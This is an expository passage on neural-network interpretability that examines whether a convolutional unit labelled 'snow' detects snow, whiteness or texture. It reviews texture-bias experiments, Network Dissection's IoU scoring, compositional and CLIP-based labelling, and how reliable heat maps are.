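VGG-16, the design of the snow unit's network, followed texture most often. But this copy had been trained on ImageNet, and the same design can learn to rely on either texture or shape, depending largely on its training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures followed shape in 81% of its answers, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs.

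Classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs doesn't seem to require much knowledge of shape. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a modified ResNet-50 that could use only 9×9-pixel patches and could not relate them to one another. Its top five predictions included the right category for 70.0% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10.0% of repainted ones. If such small patches are often enough to classify objects, they may well be enough to recognise the white, grainy surfaces that usually indicate snow.

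### Three objections, and a different experiment

The cue-conflict result led many researchers to describe convolutional networks as biased towards texture. Burgert and colleagues object to three features of the experiment.

- The texture was not only texture. Style transfer also carried over colours and pieces of outline, so a network that answered "elephant" might have been using any of these.
- The texture covered the background as well as the object. A convolutional network adds up evidence from all over the picture, so the texture had more area in its favour.
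- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouettes of the 16 kinds of object. An unsure participant may have looked for the icon with the matching outline, which would have made people seem more attached to shape.

They also object to forcing a choice between cues. When two cues conflict, a network may follow the more conspicuous one, even if it would perform well without it. They argue for testing whether a network relies on a cue by removing that cue and measuring how much accuracy drops.

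Their own experiment used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and 20 human participants, who chose from a list of names instead of icons. To suppress global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3×3 grid of tiles and shuffled the tiles. To suppress local shape, they did the same with a 6×6 grid of tiles about 37 pixels wide. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. For each edit, the table gives accuracy as a share of the accuracy on unedited photographs.

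| Suppressed | Standard ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with newer training methods | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 83.2% | 94.3% | 96.5% |
| Local shape | 27.6% | 61.8% | 76.3% |
| Texture | 79.5% | 86.7% | 97.9% |
| Colour | 92.4% | 94.8% | 99.9% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture, but nearly three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks like it rely mainly on local shape, meaning small parts and contours, and that the cue-conflict experiment may have picked this up. Newer training methods considerably reduced the loss of accuracy without changing the network's design.

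However, 80% and 28% are hard to compare because the edits were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that shuffling 36 tiles left 18% of the measured shape and all of the measured texture, whereas the smoothing filter left 80% of the shape and 52% of the texture. ResNet-50 might have lost more than a fifth of its accuracy if the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffling removed shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where tiles meet, which may themselves lower a network's accuracy. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

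The comparison with people is more secure, because people and the network saw the same edited pictures. Every edit, including the loss of texture, reduced ResNet-50's performance more than people's. So the experiment weakens the claim that convolutional networks mostly ignore shape, but the standard ResNet-50 still depended on texture more than people did.

### Something with hardly any shape

Because local shape dominates, a texture label is less plausible for most objects than the cue-conflict result suggested. A unit whose top images all show cars could be responding to wheels and windscreens, but snow has no comparable parts. Cutting a photograph of an open snowfield into 36 tiles and shuffling them still gives a picture of a snowfield. Greyscale leaves it white, and smoothing mostly turns rough snow into smooth snow. None of the four edits would change the photograph much, so snow is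 very unlike the subjects behind the averages in the table.

Burgert and colleagues found exceptions that resemble snow more closely. They repeated the edits on all 1,000 ImageNet categories and compared the losses within each one. A ResNet-50 relied more on local shape than on texture in 88.0% of the categories. But it relied unusually little on local shape for some, including stone walls, guacamole, corn, zebras and spiders' webs. People recognise most of these largely by a surface or a repeated pattern, as they do snow.

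Burgert and colleagues found a similar exception in photographs taken from above. They tested five ResNet-50s, each trained on a different collection of such photographs. Smoothing out the texture substantially reduced the accuracy of all five, and removing the colour also reduced it noticeably. They suggest that this is because many categories, such as fields and residential areas, are patterns rather than objects with outlines. Networks trained on medical images tended to depend more on colour.

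They did not test networks trained on datasets of ordinary scenes, such as Places365. A scene network has to recognise both kinds of subject, since a ski resort contains chairlifts and buildings as well as slopes. The results for stone walls and aerial photographs are probably a better guide to the slopes than the average over objects is. Those results make it quite plausible that a network learns to recognise snow mainly by its surface.

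Colour alone seems less useful to a network than shape or texture alone. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed two cues at once, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and lost nearly all their accuracy with only colour. This is weak evidence against labelling a unit "white", because a whiteness unit doesn't need to identify a ski resort by itself. Later layers can combine its output with those of units for slopes, trees and sky.

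### Estimating how many units encode shape or texture

Experiments on a whole network cannot show how the work is divided among its units. Islam and colleagues tried to estimate this division by redrawing photographs of objects in five textures and comparing each unit's output on pairs of these pictures.

In a shape pair, both pictures come from the same photograph but have different textures. In a texture pair, they show different kinds of object in the same texture. If a unit responds to texture, its outputs for the two pictures in a texture pair should rise and fall together over many pairs, whatever the objects are. The strength of this relationship is the correlation coefficient ρ. It sets a lower limit on the mutual information, which is how much one output reveals about the other:

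mutual information ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ²)

The limit holds if the unit's outputs follow a bell curve. With natural logarithms, a correlation of 0.8 gives at least 0.51 and a correlation of 0.1 gives about 0.005. A unit with a correlation of 0.8 for texture pairs and 0.1 for shape pairs would therefore carry a lot of information about texture and very little about shape.

Islam and colleagues added up the correlations of all units in a layer, once for shape and once for texture. They then used the softmax, a standard formula, to turn the two totals and a fixed baseline into shares that add up to 100%. For the 2,048 units in the last stage of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, these shares came to 349 units for shape, 692 for texture and 1,007 for everything else.

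| ResNet-50 | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, ordinary ImageNet | 12.5% | 42.2% |
| Last stage, ordinary ImageNet | 17.0% | 33.8% |
| Last stage, repainted ImageNet | 26.2% | 23.3% |

The changes across the table are more informative than the numbers themselves. Texture has a smaller share in later layers, and training on repainted pictures gives shape the larger share, which agrees with the change that Geirhos and colleagues found in the network's answers. But the figure of 692 is texture's share of the layer converted into a number of units, not a count of individually identified texture units. A softmax gives every property some share, so the method would yield some shape units even in a layer where no unit tracked shape.

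Islam and colleagues compared their estimate with the number of units that Network Dissection labelled as a material, texture or colour. For the same ResNet-50, they estimated 692 units, while Network Dissection labelled 499. The two methods agreed fairly well on which networks had more such units. Islam and colleagues attributed the difference in totals to the settings and pictures that each method uses.

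They also ranked individual units by how much information they carried about shape or texture. To test whether the ranking mattered, they trained a small extra network to outline and name objects using only the outputs of the ResNet-50's last stage. With all units present, it scored 50.9 out of 100 for how well its labelled regions matched the true ones. The score fell to 38.0 without the 300 units most specific to shape, to 37.6 without the 300 most specific to texture, and to 40.0 without 300 units that ranked highly for neither. Because these losses are similar, the ranking is weak evidence of what the extra network used each group of units for.

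The method has a more basic problem with snow, because redrawing a photograph in a new texture usually changes its colours too. Burgert and colleagues found the same fault in the cue-conflict pictures. A unit that responds to white would give similar outputs for any two pictures that shared a pale texture, so the method would count it as a texture unit. The "texture" share therefore probably includes both colour and texture units, which the estimate does not separate.

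### The layer that contains the snow unit

Bau and colleagues applied a similar idea to single units in the supplement to their paper, where they used restyled pictures to analyse how sensitive units are to texture and shape. Their method was based on that of Geirhos and colleagues. It can help with a unit labelled "airplane", since an airplane keeps its outline when its surface changes. Snow has little outline to begin with, and restyling removes its whiteness and grain. If the snow unit stopped responding to restyled snow, it could be a whiteness unit, a texture unit or a good snow detector.

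The labels in the snow unit's layer give a rough idea of what it detects. Its units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers earlier matched 28 kinds of object, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. Colours are a small minority of the labels, but they are still present in the last convolutional layer, so a whiteness unit there is quite possible.

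These are counts of different labels, not of units, so they do not give the prior odds of "snow" against "white". Counting the units under each label would not be enough either, because a unit that detects whiteness could be labelled "snow" if it was most active on snow.

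## Can a score against labelled images tell snow from white?

Network Dissection labelled the unit "snow" after comparing it with more than a thousand concepts. These included "white", so the method could have returned that label instead, whereas people who look at nine snowy pictures are unlikely to think of "white".

### From an activation map to a label

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built a probe set called Broden for *Network Dissection* from five existing collections of labelled pictures. It covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most of the labels mark individual pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to whole pictures. Software also gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so the same patch can be labelled both "snow" and "white".

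The method has six steps.

1. Run every picture through the network and keep the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only the highest 0.5% of all the numbers on those maps exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled picture, filling in the values between the original points.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. The marked pixels are the unit's mask.
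5. For each concept, count the pixels that are in both the mask and the concept, and divide by the number that are in either. This is the intersection over union, or IoU, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The counts cover all pictures that have labels of the same kind, such as objects or textures.
6. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU. If the IoU is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector of that concept.

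Scores are usually far below 1, partly because the maps are coarse. In the snow unit's layer, a map has 14×14 numbers for a photograph of 224×224 pixels, so each number covers a block of 16×16 pixels. The "airplane" unit in that layer has an IoU of only 0.09, although its peak output separates airplanes from other objects fairly well.

The snow unit got its label from a revised version of the method, which Bau and colleagues used in 2020.

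| | 2017 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Broden | Places365 photographs held back from training |
| Share of positions the unit marks | Highest 0.5% | Highest 1% |
| Source of the object labels | People | A segmentation network, which outlines and names things in a picture |
| Candidate labels | 1,197, including textures and scenes | 1,825, without textures or scenes |
| Colour names | 11 | 11 |

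### An advantage over looking at top images

Network Dissection scores each unit over the whole probe set. If a unit responds to white walls and paper as readily as to snow, its mask overlaps poorly with the regions labelled "snow", and the label "white" may score higher.

An experiment with random mixtures suggests that this makes a difference. In 2017, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with 256 random mixtures of them, chosen so that no information was lost. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators, who looked only at the sentences with the highest activations, found patterns in random mixtures about as often as in single neurons. They were studying a language model, so the two results don't contradict each other.

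*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes a random mixture of units whose top images looked like those of a consistent head detector. Over the whole probe set, however, the mixture's IoU for heads was lower than a single unit's.

### How "snow" can beat "white"

Colour labels are a safeguard, but they are at a disadvantage because colours cover so much of a photograph. In an invented example, a unit marks 1,000 of the 100,000 pixels in a collection.

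| | Pixels covered | Of these, marked by the unit | Pixels covered or marked | IoU | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1,200 | 700 | 1,500 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| White | 6,000 | 950 | 6,050 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Network Dissection would label this unit "snow", although 95% of the marked area is white and only 70% is snow. White could not have outscored snow, because even if every marked pixel were white, its IoU would be only 1,000/6,000, or 0.17. The unit reaches 94% of the highest possible score for white, but only 56% of the highest for snow.

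This limit applies to any concept that covers more pixels than the unit marks. If the unit marks a share m of all pixels and the concept covers a larger share c, then

IoU ≤ m / c.

Every pixel has exactly one of eleven colour names, so a colour covers about 9% of the pixels on average. For a colour with that coverage, the highest possible IoU is about 0.055 when the unit marks 0.5% of pixels, and 0.11 when it marks 1%. In the 2017 version, a colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels cannot reach the 0.04 cut-off, even if every pixel the unit marks has that colour.

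White can still score higher than snow if the unit responds equally to all white surfaces. Assume all the snow in the invented collection is white. Snow then makes up a fifth of the white area, so about 190 of the 950 marked white pixels would be snow. The IoU would be 0.09 for snow and 0.16 for white, so the unit would correctly get the label "white".

But "snow" scores higher than "white" once about 300 of the 1,000 marked pixels are snow. A unit that measures whiteness could easily exceed that number, because it marks only the whitest pixels, and sunlit snow may be whiter than most walls and paper. If a looser threshold marked the 6,000 whitest pixels, the same unit would be labelled "white", with an IoU of 1 for white and 0.2 for snow.

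### What the unit marks outside the snow

The masks contain more information than the winning label. The next table divides the same collection's pixels by whether they are snow and whether they are white, still assuming that all the snow is white.

| Kind of pixel | Number | Marked by the unit | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| White snow | 1,200 | 700 | 58% |
| Snow of another colour | 0 | 0 | No data |
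| White, not snow | 4,800 | 250 | 5% |
| Neither | 94,000 | 50 | 0.05% |

Of the 300 pixels the unit marks that are not snow, 250 are white, although only about 5% of the area without snow is white. Its false alarms are therefore closely tied to whiteness. But the unit marks white snow 11 times as often as other white surfaces, so it does not simply respond to anything labelled "white". It might respond to snow, to the whitest surfaces, or to surfaces that are white and fine-grained.

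Pictures of snow in another colour would help to decide between these, but the collection has none, and a score calculated from it cannot make up for the empty row. Researchers who have already run Network Dissection could still publish such a table without collecting new pictures, and it would show readers which combinations are missing.

### Rivals that could not win

Of the five candidate labels for the snow unit, the 2020 version of the method had only two in its vocabulary.

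| Candidate | Available in 2017 | Available in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| White | Yes | Yes |
| Bright | No | No |
| Smooth or fine-grained | Only named patterns such as "bumpy" or "freckled" | No |
| Winter scene | "Mountain snowy", as a scene label | No |
| Snow | Yes | Yes |

In 2017, Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit will not score well if it matches a concept missing from the labels. Such a unit may also score well on a related concept that is present. For example, a unit that responds to smooth, pale ground could get the label "snow" because no closer label is available. The snow unit's label is therefore some evidence against "white", but almost no evidence about texture or setting.

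The 2017 vocabulary was broader, but the method did not compare texture labels with "snow" on the same pictures. It scored textures only on pictures with texture labels, and objects only on pictures with object labels. A unit's response to the grain of snow in a landscape therefore did not affect its texture scores unless that landscape also had a texture label.

### A second network decides what counts as snow

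In the 2020 version, a segmentation network outlined the snow. Bau and colleagues report that the network's mean IoU against correct outlines was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. The figure for objects is an average over many kinds, so the network may be much better or worse at snow.

Segmentation mistakes unrelated to the unit would mostly lower its score. Mistakes that both networks share are a more serious risk because they can raise it. In the invented collection, suppose the segmentation network wrongly labels as snow 200 of the white pixels that the unit marks, perhaps on pale rock. The apparent snow area grows to 1,400 pixels and the overlap to 900, so the unit's IoU for snow rises from 0.47 to 0.60.

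Such an error is plausible because the segmentation network also learned from photographs in which snow is usually white. Software assigns the colour labels directly from each pixel's red, green and blue values, so they do not have this problem. But they may divide a single snowfield into "white" in the sun and "blue" or "grey" in the shade, which would lower the unit's score for "white" if it responded to the whole snowfield.

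### The best of 1,825 labels

The method compares 1,825 concepts with each of the 512 units in the layer, which makes 934,400 scores. Even among so many, pure chance is unlikely to explain a score above the cut-off, because a unit that marked 1% of the pixels at random would have an expected IoU below 0.01 for any concept.

A bigger worry is that related concepts can score almost equally. "Snow", "mountain" and "white" often occur in the same photographs, so a unit that matches one will partly match the others. "Snow" might have the highest score by a wide margin or by a thousandth, and readers can't tell which from the label alone. Publishing the scores of the runners-up as well would solve this.

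*Network Dissection* also includes units that its software and people labelled differently. The software labelled one unit in the fourth layer of a scene-trained AlexNet "crosswalk", where people had written "horizontal lines". A pedestrian crossing consists largely of parallel stripes, so a unit that detected only stripes could match the "crosswalk" label well. For another unit in the same layer, the software chose the pattern, "chequered", and people chose the object, "windows". Neither case shows which label was right, but both show that an object and a simpler pattern can each seem to fit the same unit.

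A unit in GoogLeNet, another scene-trained network, is closer to the snow problem. Bau and colleagues describe it as responding to "white ellipsoids and jets". Their project page gives its IoU as 0.144 and appears to list it under "airplane". If so, a unit can score well above the cut-off for an object and still respond to other things with a similar colour and shape.

The researchers also asked people to check the labels. Each person saw 15 highly activating images with the active regions highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet, people approved 71% of the software's labels and 91% of the human ones. Zhou and colleagues report that people approved 39% of the software's labels and 96% of the human ones for texture units, and 67% and 100% for colour units. The layer had only 23 texture units and 12 colour units, so these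 percentages are rough, but they suggest the software is least reliable for textures. The check also has the weakness of any rating based only on strongly activating images.

### Snowy mountains early in training

The label "mountain snowy" was common among the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of one scene network early in training, and rare later. The labels come from Network Dissection results that MIT CSAIL published for snapshots of that layer. The network is apparently the AlexNet that Zhou, Bau and colleagues trained on Places205, a collection of scene photographs related to Places365.

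In an early snapshot, ten units are labelled "mountain snowy", all with an IoU of 0.04 or more, and none is labelled "snow" or "white". In a later MIT CSAIL snapshot, four units are labelled "mountain snowy", but only one reaches 0.04. In a third, still later snapshot, MIT CSAIL lists two, both below 0.04. The table tracks the original ten units.

| Unit | Early snapshot | Later snapshot | Third snapshot |
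|---|---|---|---|
| 138 | Mountain snowy, 0.12 | Mountain snowy, 0.14 | Mountain, 0.14 |
| 173 | Mountain snowy, 0.09 | Mountain snowy, 0.03 | Mountain snowy, 0.02 |
| 213 | Mountain snowy, 0.09 | Mountain, 0.03 | Mountain, 0.03 |
| 226 | Mountain snowy, 0.07 | Zigzagged, 0.01 | Zigzagged, 0.02 |
| 249 | Mountain snowy, 0.07 | Tree, 0.05 | Tree, 0.05 |
| 192 | Mountain snowy, 0.06 | Mountain snowy, 0.03 | Mountain snowy, 0.03 |
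| 154 | Mountain snowy, 0.06 | Rock, 0.02 | Rock, 0.02 |
| 183 | Mountain snowy, 0.05 | Sink, 0.04 | Sink, 0.03 |
| 218 | Mountain snowy, 0.04 | Mountain snowy, 0.03 | Lacelike, 0.02 |
| 83 | Mountain snowy, 0.04 | Bus, 0.05 | Bus, 0.05 |

These units may have first responded to something simple that snowy mountains have in common, such as large pale areas next to dark ones, and specialised later. The layer as a whole became more varied. In the early snapshot, 88 units reached the cut-off and covered 29 concepts, and in the next, 102 units covered 64. Some units may have kept responding to pale surfaces. That would fit sinks, which are often white, but not trees or most buses.

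The way the method scores scenes could also be part of the explanation. "Mountain snowy" applies to whole pictures, so a unit that marks the sky above a mountain scores as well as one that marks the snow. Scene labels average only 38 pictures each, so a few pictures may strongly affect the scores. A unit can also get a new label without changing much. Unit 138's label went from "mountain snowy" to "mountain" while its rounded score stayed at 0.14, perhaps because one label narrowly overtook the other.

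Zhou and colleagues report that unit 138 matched snowy mountains as early as iteration 2,446, less than 1% of the way through the basic training of 300,000 iterations. They did not find that the layer's units generally began as texture or material detectors and later became object detectors. This counts somewhat against the first hypothesis, although units can specialise without following that pattern.

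There is clearer evidence that a unit can keep responding to a simple visual property after its label changes. Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet objects and trained it further on scenes. The labels of 117 of its 256 units changed. The researchers judged the old and new labels similar in texture for 31 of these units, in colour for 18 and in shape for 47. One unit first detected white dogs, was then labelled "white" and "crystalline", and ended as a waterfall detector. Its labels have little in common apart from pale surfaces. No test showed that whiteness caused its response, but the case shows how an object label could hide a colour the unit had responded to all along.

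### Which scores fall when the labels are wrong

IoU is only one way to compare a unit with a label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* puts the scores from 19 studies into a common framework, in which each score compares two lists. The first records how strongly the unit responds to each input, which may be a picture or a pixel. The second records whether the concept is present in each input, according to people, a dataset or another model. The studies differ mainly in the formula they use to compare the lists.

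Asking people whether a label fits a unit's top images measures what the paper calls recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that contain the concept. Zhou and colleagues called this "precision" in 2014 because they treated the unit as a detector of the concept, whereas the newer paper treats the label as a prediction of when the unit will be active. There, precision is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit. Recall alone cannot rule out a label that is too broad. "Animal" gets perfect recall for a unit that responds only to pets, because all pets are animals.

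The paper tests 18 scores in two ways.

- In the missing-labels test, the researchers randomly remove half of the concept's positive labels. The concept becomes too narrow.
- In the extra-labels test, they randomly add positive labels until there are twice as many. The concept becomes too broad.

A good score should fall whether the researchers add labels or remove them. They ran the tests on units from vision and language models, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in every test. Recall never fell when they added labels, and precision fell for only 46% of real units when they removed labels.

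The five scores that passed were IoU, the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Calculating the last requires the unit's full range of outputs, but the other four can be calculated for the invented collection by treating each pixel as marked or unmarked.

| Score | Snow | White | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.95 | No |
| Precision | 0.58 | 0.16 | No |
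| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.95 | No |
| IoU | 0.47 | 0.16 | Yes |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Correlation | 0.64 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 0.64 | 0.39 | Yes |

Recall and balanced accuracy favour "white", and both failed the extra-labels test. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of marked pixels that have the concept and the share of unmarked pixels that lack it. When the unit is active on few pixels, a broad label hardly lowers this score, because so many unmarked pixels lack the concept.

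The researchers also compared the scores on units whose function they already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. They measured how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. IoU and F1 both reached 0.81, and recall reached 0.67. Correlation may do better than IoU because it uses the strength of every response, whereas IoU only uses whether a response exceeds a threshold. Cosine similarity has the drawback of being very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

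### Why a score can pass and still choose the wrong label

The paper describes passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score, and snow illustrates why. In the invented collection, removing half of the snow labels at random would lower the IoU for snow from 0.47 to about 0.28, and doubling them at random would lower it to about 0.26. IoU therefore passes both tests here, but "snow" would still get the highest IoU if the unit were only marking the whitest pixels.

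Random labels are easy to recognise as wrong because, when the researchers double the snow labels, nearly all of the extra ones land on ordinary pixels that the unit ignores. Wrong labels on white surfaces would be harder to recognise, because a whiteness unit is most likely to respond to those surfaces. The researchers also tested real broader categories instead of random labels and found essentially the same results. This makes the tests more realistic, but a broader category is not the same as a confound that almost always accompanies the concept.

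A score can separate "snow" from "white" only if some pictures fit one label and not the other. Places365 has many such pictures, including kitchens, bathrooms and other rooms with white surfaces. The snow unit's label is therefore reasonable evidence that the unit does not respond equally to everything white. The dataset probably has far fewer pictures of snow under coloured light, or of white ground that looks like snow but isn't, so researchers may have to collect or make them.

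### Labels that combine several concepts

A unit that responds to snow and also to some white clouds fits neither "snow" nor "white". *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) extends Network Dissection by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Its search starts with single concepts, then adds another at each step and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, until the formulas reach a fixed length.

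Suppose that clouds cover 300 pixels of the invented collection, including all 250 of the white pixels that the unit marks outside the snow. The formula "snow OR cloud" then has an IoU of 0.61, compared with 0.47 for "snow". This would show that the unit also responds to clouds, which the single label did not show, but not whether it responds to both because they are white.

A search that keeps only ten formulas at each step can miss the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU. This removes one source of error, but the best formula still depends on the images and the available concepts.

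*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) addresses a problem that matters more for snow, which is that earlier formulas described only a unit's highest activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) explains that the newer method divides the activation range into five parts and finds a formula for each. A whiteness unit might get "snow" for the highest part and "wall OR cloud" for the one below, which would strongly suggest that "snow" is too narrow a label. All these methods need images with the concepts outlined. *CoSy* (2024) notes that compositional labels are mainly suitable for convolutional units.

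### Labels without outlines

Outlining objects in thousands of photographs is expensive, so some newer methods rely on models such as CLIP instead of labelled concepts. *Beyond Top Activations* describes two of them, CLIP-Dissect and FALCON. Such methods can test many more labels, including "smooth white surface" and "winter landscape", which were missing from the 2020 vocabulary.

But the labels then depend on what CLIP associates with each picture. A snowy photograph may match "snow" better than "white" because captions usually name things rather than their colours. Arias and colleagues also found that CLIP seldom names white when another colour is present, which is another reason for caution.

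In one version of this approach, Bouanani and colleagues match labels to units with one set of text-and-image models and score the labels with another. This reduces the risk that the scoring repeats mistakes made in the labelling, although both sets of models may have learned similar associations from captions. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to label units over several rounds, without additional training, and works with both convolutional networks and newer designs. *Beyond Top Activations* also describes MAIA, in which a language model can generate new pictures or edit existing ones before choosing a label. Such a system could test the snow unit on blue snow and white sand, but it might not produce those pictures.

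## Do heat maps or synthetic images settle the question?

Unlike Network Dissection, which can only choose among labels that someone has supplied, heat maps and synthetic images need no labels. A heat map, or attribution map, colours a photograph according to how much each part contributed to a network's answer or to one unit's output. A synthetic image is one that an algorithm generates from scratch to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Either can provide evidence against some of the rival labels for the snow unit, but neither is well suited to showing whether the unit responds to snow or only to its colour and texture.

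### Snow and its whiteness share the same pixels

One way to make a heat map is to cover each part of the picture in turn and record how much the output changes, as Zhou and colleagues did to measure receptive fields. Other methods use the gradient, which is how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Both approaches give each position in the picture a score.

Suppose a heat map for the snow unit highlights a ski slope and leaves the trees and chairlift dark. That counts against "winter scene", because the trees and chairlift are part of the scene but contributed little. But the map doesn't distinguish between "white", "bright", "fine-grained" and "snow", because all four describe the slope, and a more accurate map would highlight the same slope.

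*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this difficulty in general terms, noting that heat maps make it hard to judge the importance of properties that overlap in the picture, such as background texture and colour cast. The SpRAy method can partly get round this by grouping pictures according to their attribution scores. The scores can come from a deeper layer, where texture and colour cast may have separate channels, so the groups can reveal two strategies behind heat maps that look alike. But labelling one strategy "snow" and the other "white" requires knowing what those channels respond to, which is the point in dispute for the snow unit.

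Heat maps work much better when the confound has its own place in the picture. *Cluster Paths* (2025) examines a network that had learned to rely on a coloured square added to photographs of animals. For red and blue squares, four attribution methods placed almost all the importance inside the square. But a highlighted square could mean the network used its colour, outline or sharp edges. A separate comparison gave clearer evidence for colour. For each test picture, the researchers found the 75 training pictures with the most similar activations and checked how many had a square of the same colour.

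Texture that covers a whole picture is harder to locate with a heat map. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a negative result for heat maps of a program that detects AI-generated images, where the evidence is a texture statistic spread over the picture and not a compact object. The paper limits this conclusion to its own task, but an open snowfield is a similar case. The paper also warns that applied papers typically print a few maps as illustrations, so readers can't tell an informative map from one that tends to highlight a certain part of the picture. Snow on the ground is usually in the lower part of a photograph, so a method that always highlighted the lower half would often seem to have found the snow.

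### Wolves, huskies and light ground

Islam and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by their background. It comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who deliberately made it unreliable to test whether explanations would help people notice. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Its inputs came from the first pooling layer of Google's pre-trained Inception network. On another 60 photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow "or light background at the bottom" and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

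Their explanation method, LIME, divides a photograph into regions and hides different combinations of them. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the classifier's answer from which regions are visible. The explanation is the set of regions with the largest weights in that formula.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again.

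| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow, the background or an equivalent | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped a lot. But no comparison group answered twice without seeing them, so part of the change may have come from taking a second look. The experiment does not show whether the classifier used snow or pale ground. Three evaluators read the students' reasons and counted "snow, background, or equivalent" as the right insight, so "snow" and "light ground" could both be correct answers. LIME only highlighted regions, and people supplied the word "snow". When LIME hides a snowy region, it also hides the region's white colour and grainy texture.

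Training also did little to teach the classifier the difference, because among its 20 training photographs, every wolf photograph had snow in it and no husky photograph did. Even a clear answer would have been about the whole classifier rather than a unit inside it.

### Do heat maps reflect what the network learned?

How sensible a heat map looks is a poor guide to whether it is accurate. A map that highlights snow is easy to believe because people expect that from a snow detector. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that users may also reject a map that correctly highlights a shortcut the network relies on, because they expected to see the object highlighted.

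In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of accuracy. They trained networks on three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In the balanced version, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it carried no information about which animal was shown. The third version had no watermarks.

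The networks trained on the confounded version learned to use the watermark. Clark and colleagues measured how often a network ranked a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, where guessing gives 50%. These networks scored 92% when the watermark was still more common on dogs, but only 79% when it was equally common on both animals. A useful heat map should therefore give the watermark much more importance in these networks than in those trained on the balanced version.

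Clark and colleagues tried five popular attribution methods and found that the pictures a network had learned from made little difference to the results. When a test picture had the watermark, that area received about twice the average importance, whichever version of the pictures the network had learned from. Without the watermark, the same area received about the average. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's relative importance, while whether the network had learned from confounded or balanced pictures explained at most 3%. The watermark received the most importance in networks that had never seen one during training. A simple edge-detecting filter, with no trained network, gave similar results.

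Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how much something stands out in the test picture, through its brightness or contrast. To find out which mattered more, they reversed how brightness was coded, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The pictures were the same, and the networks performed about as well as before. But two of the methods, Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, now gave the area less importance when the watermark was there. Integrated Gradients did the same for two of the three training versions. The other two methods still gave the watermark more importance.

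A small calculation suggests how this can happen. Integrated Gradients compares a picture with a baseline, often all zeros, and divides the change in output among the pixels. With a zero baseline and a unit that adds up weighted pixels, each pixel's share is its weight times its value. The table gives the shares of two pixels with equal weights, one showing snow and the other dark rock.

| | Usual code, weight 1 | Reversed code, weight −1 |
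|---|---|---|
| Snow pixel | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × −1 = −0.1 |
| Rock pixel | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.8 × −1 = −0.8 |

Adding 2 to the bias in the reversed code makes the unit's output the same in both columns. If we ignore the signs, as Clark and colleagues did, snow is the more important pixel in the usual code and rock is the more important one in the reversed code. Both maps are correct, because one compares the picture with a black image and the other with a white image. But a map of the snow unit in the usual code may highlight snow partly because snow is so far from black.

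Their second experiment is closer to the snow problem because it changed the lightness of whole pictures. It used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, stored as separate numbers for hue, lightness and saturation, so an attribution method can give importance to lightness itself as well as to a place in the picture. In the confounded version, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on this version scored 97% on similar pictures, but 64% when lightness no longer indicated the category.

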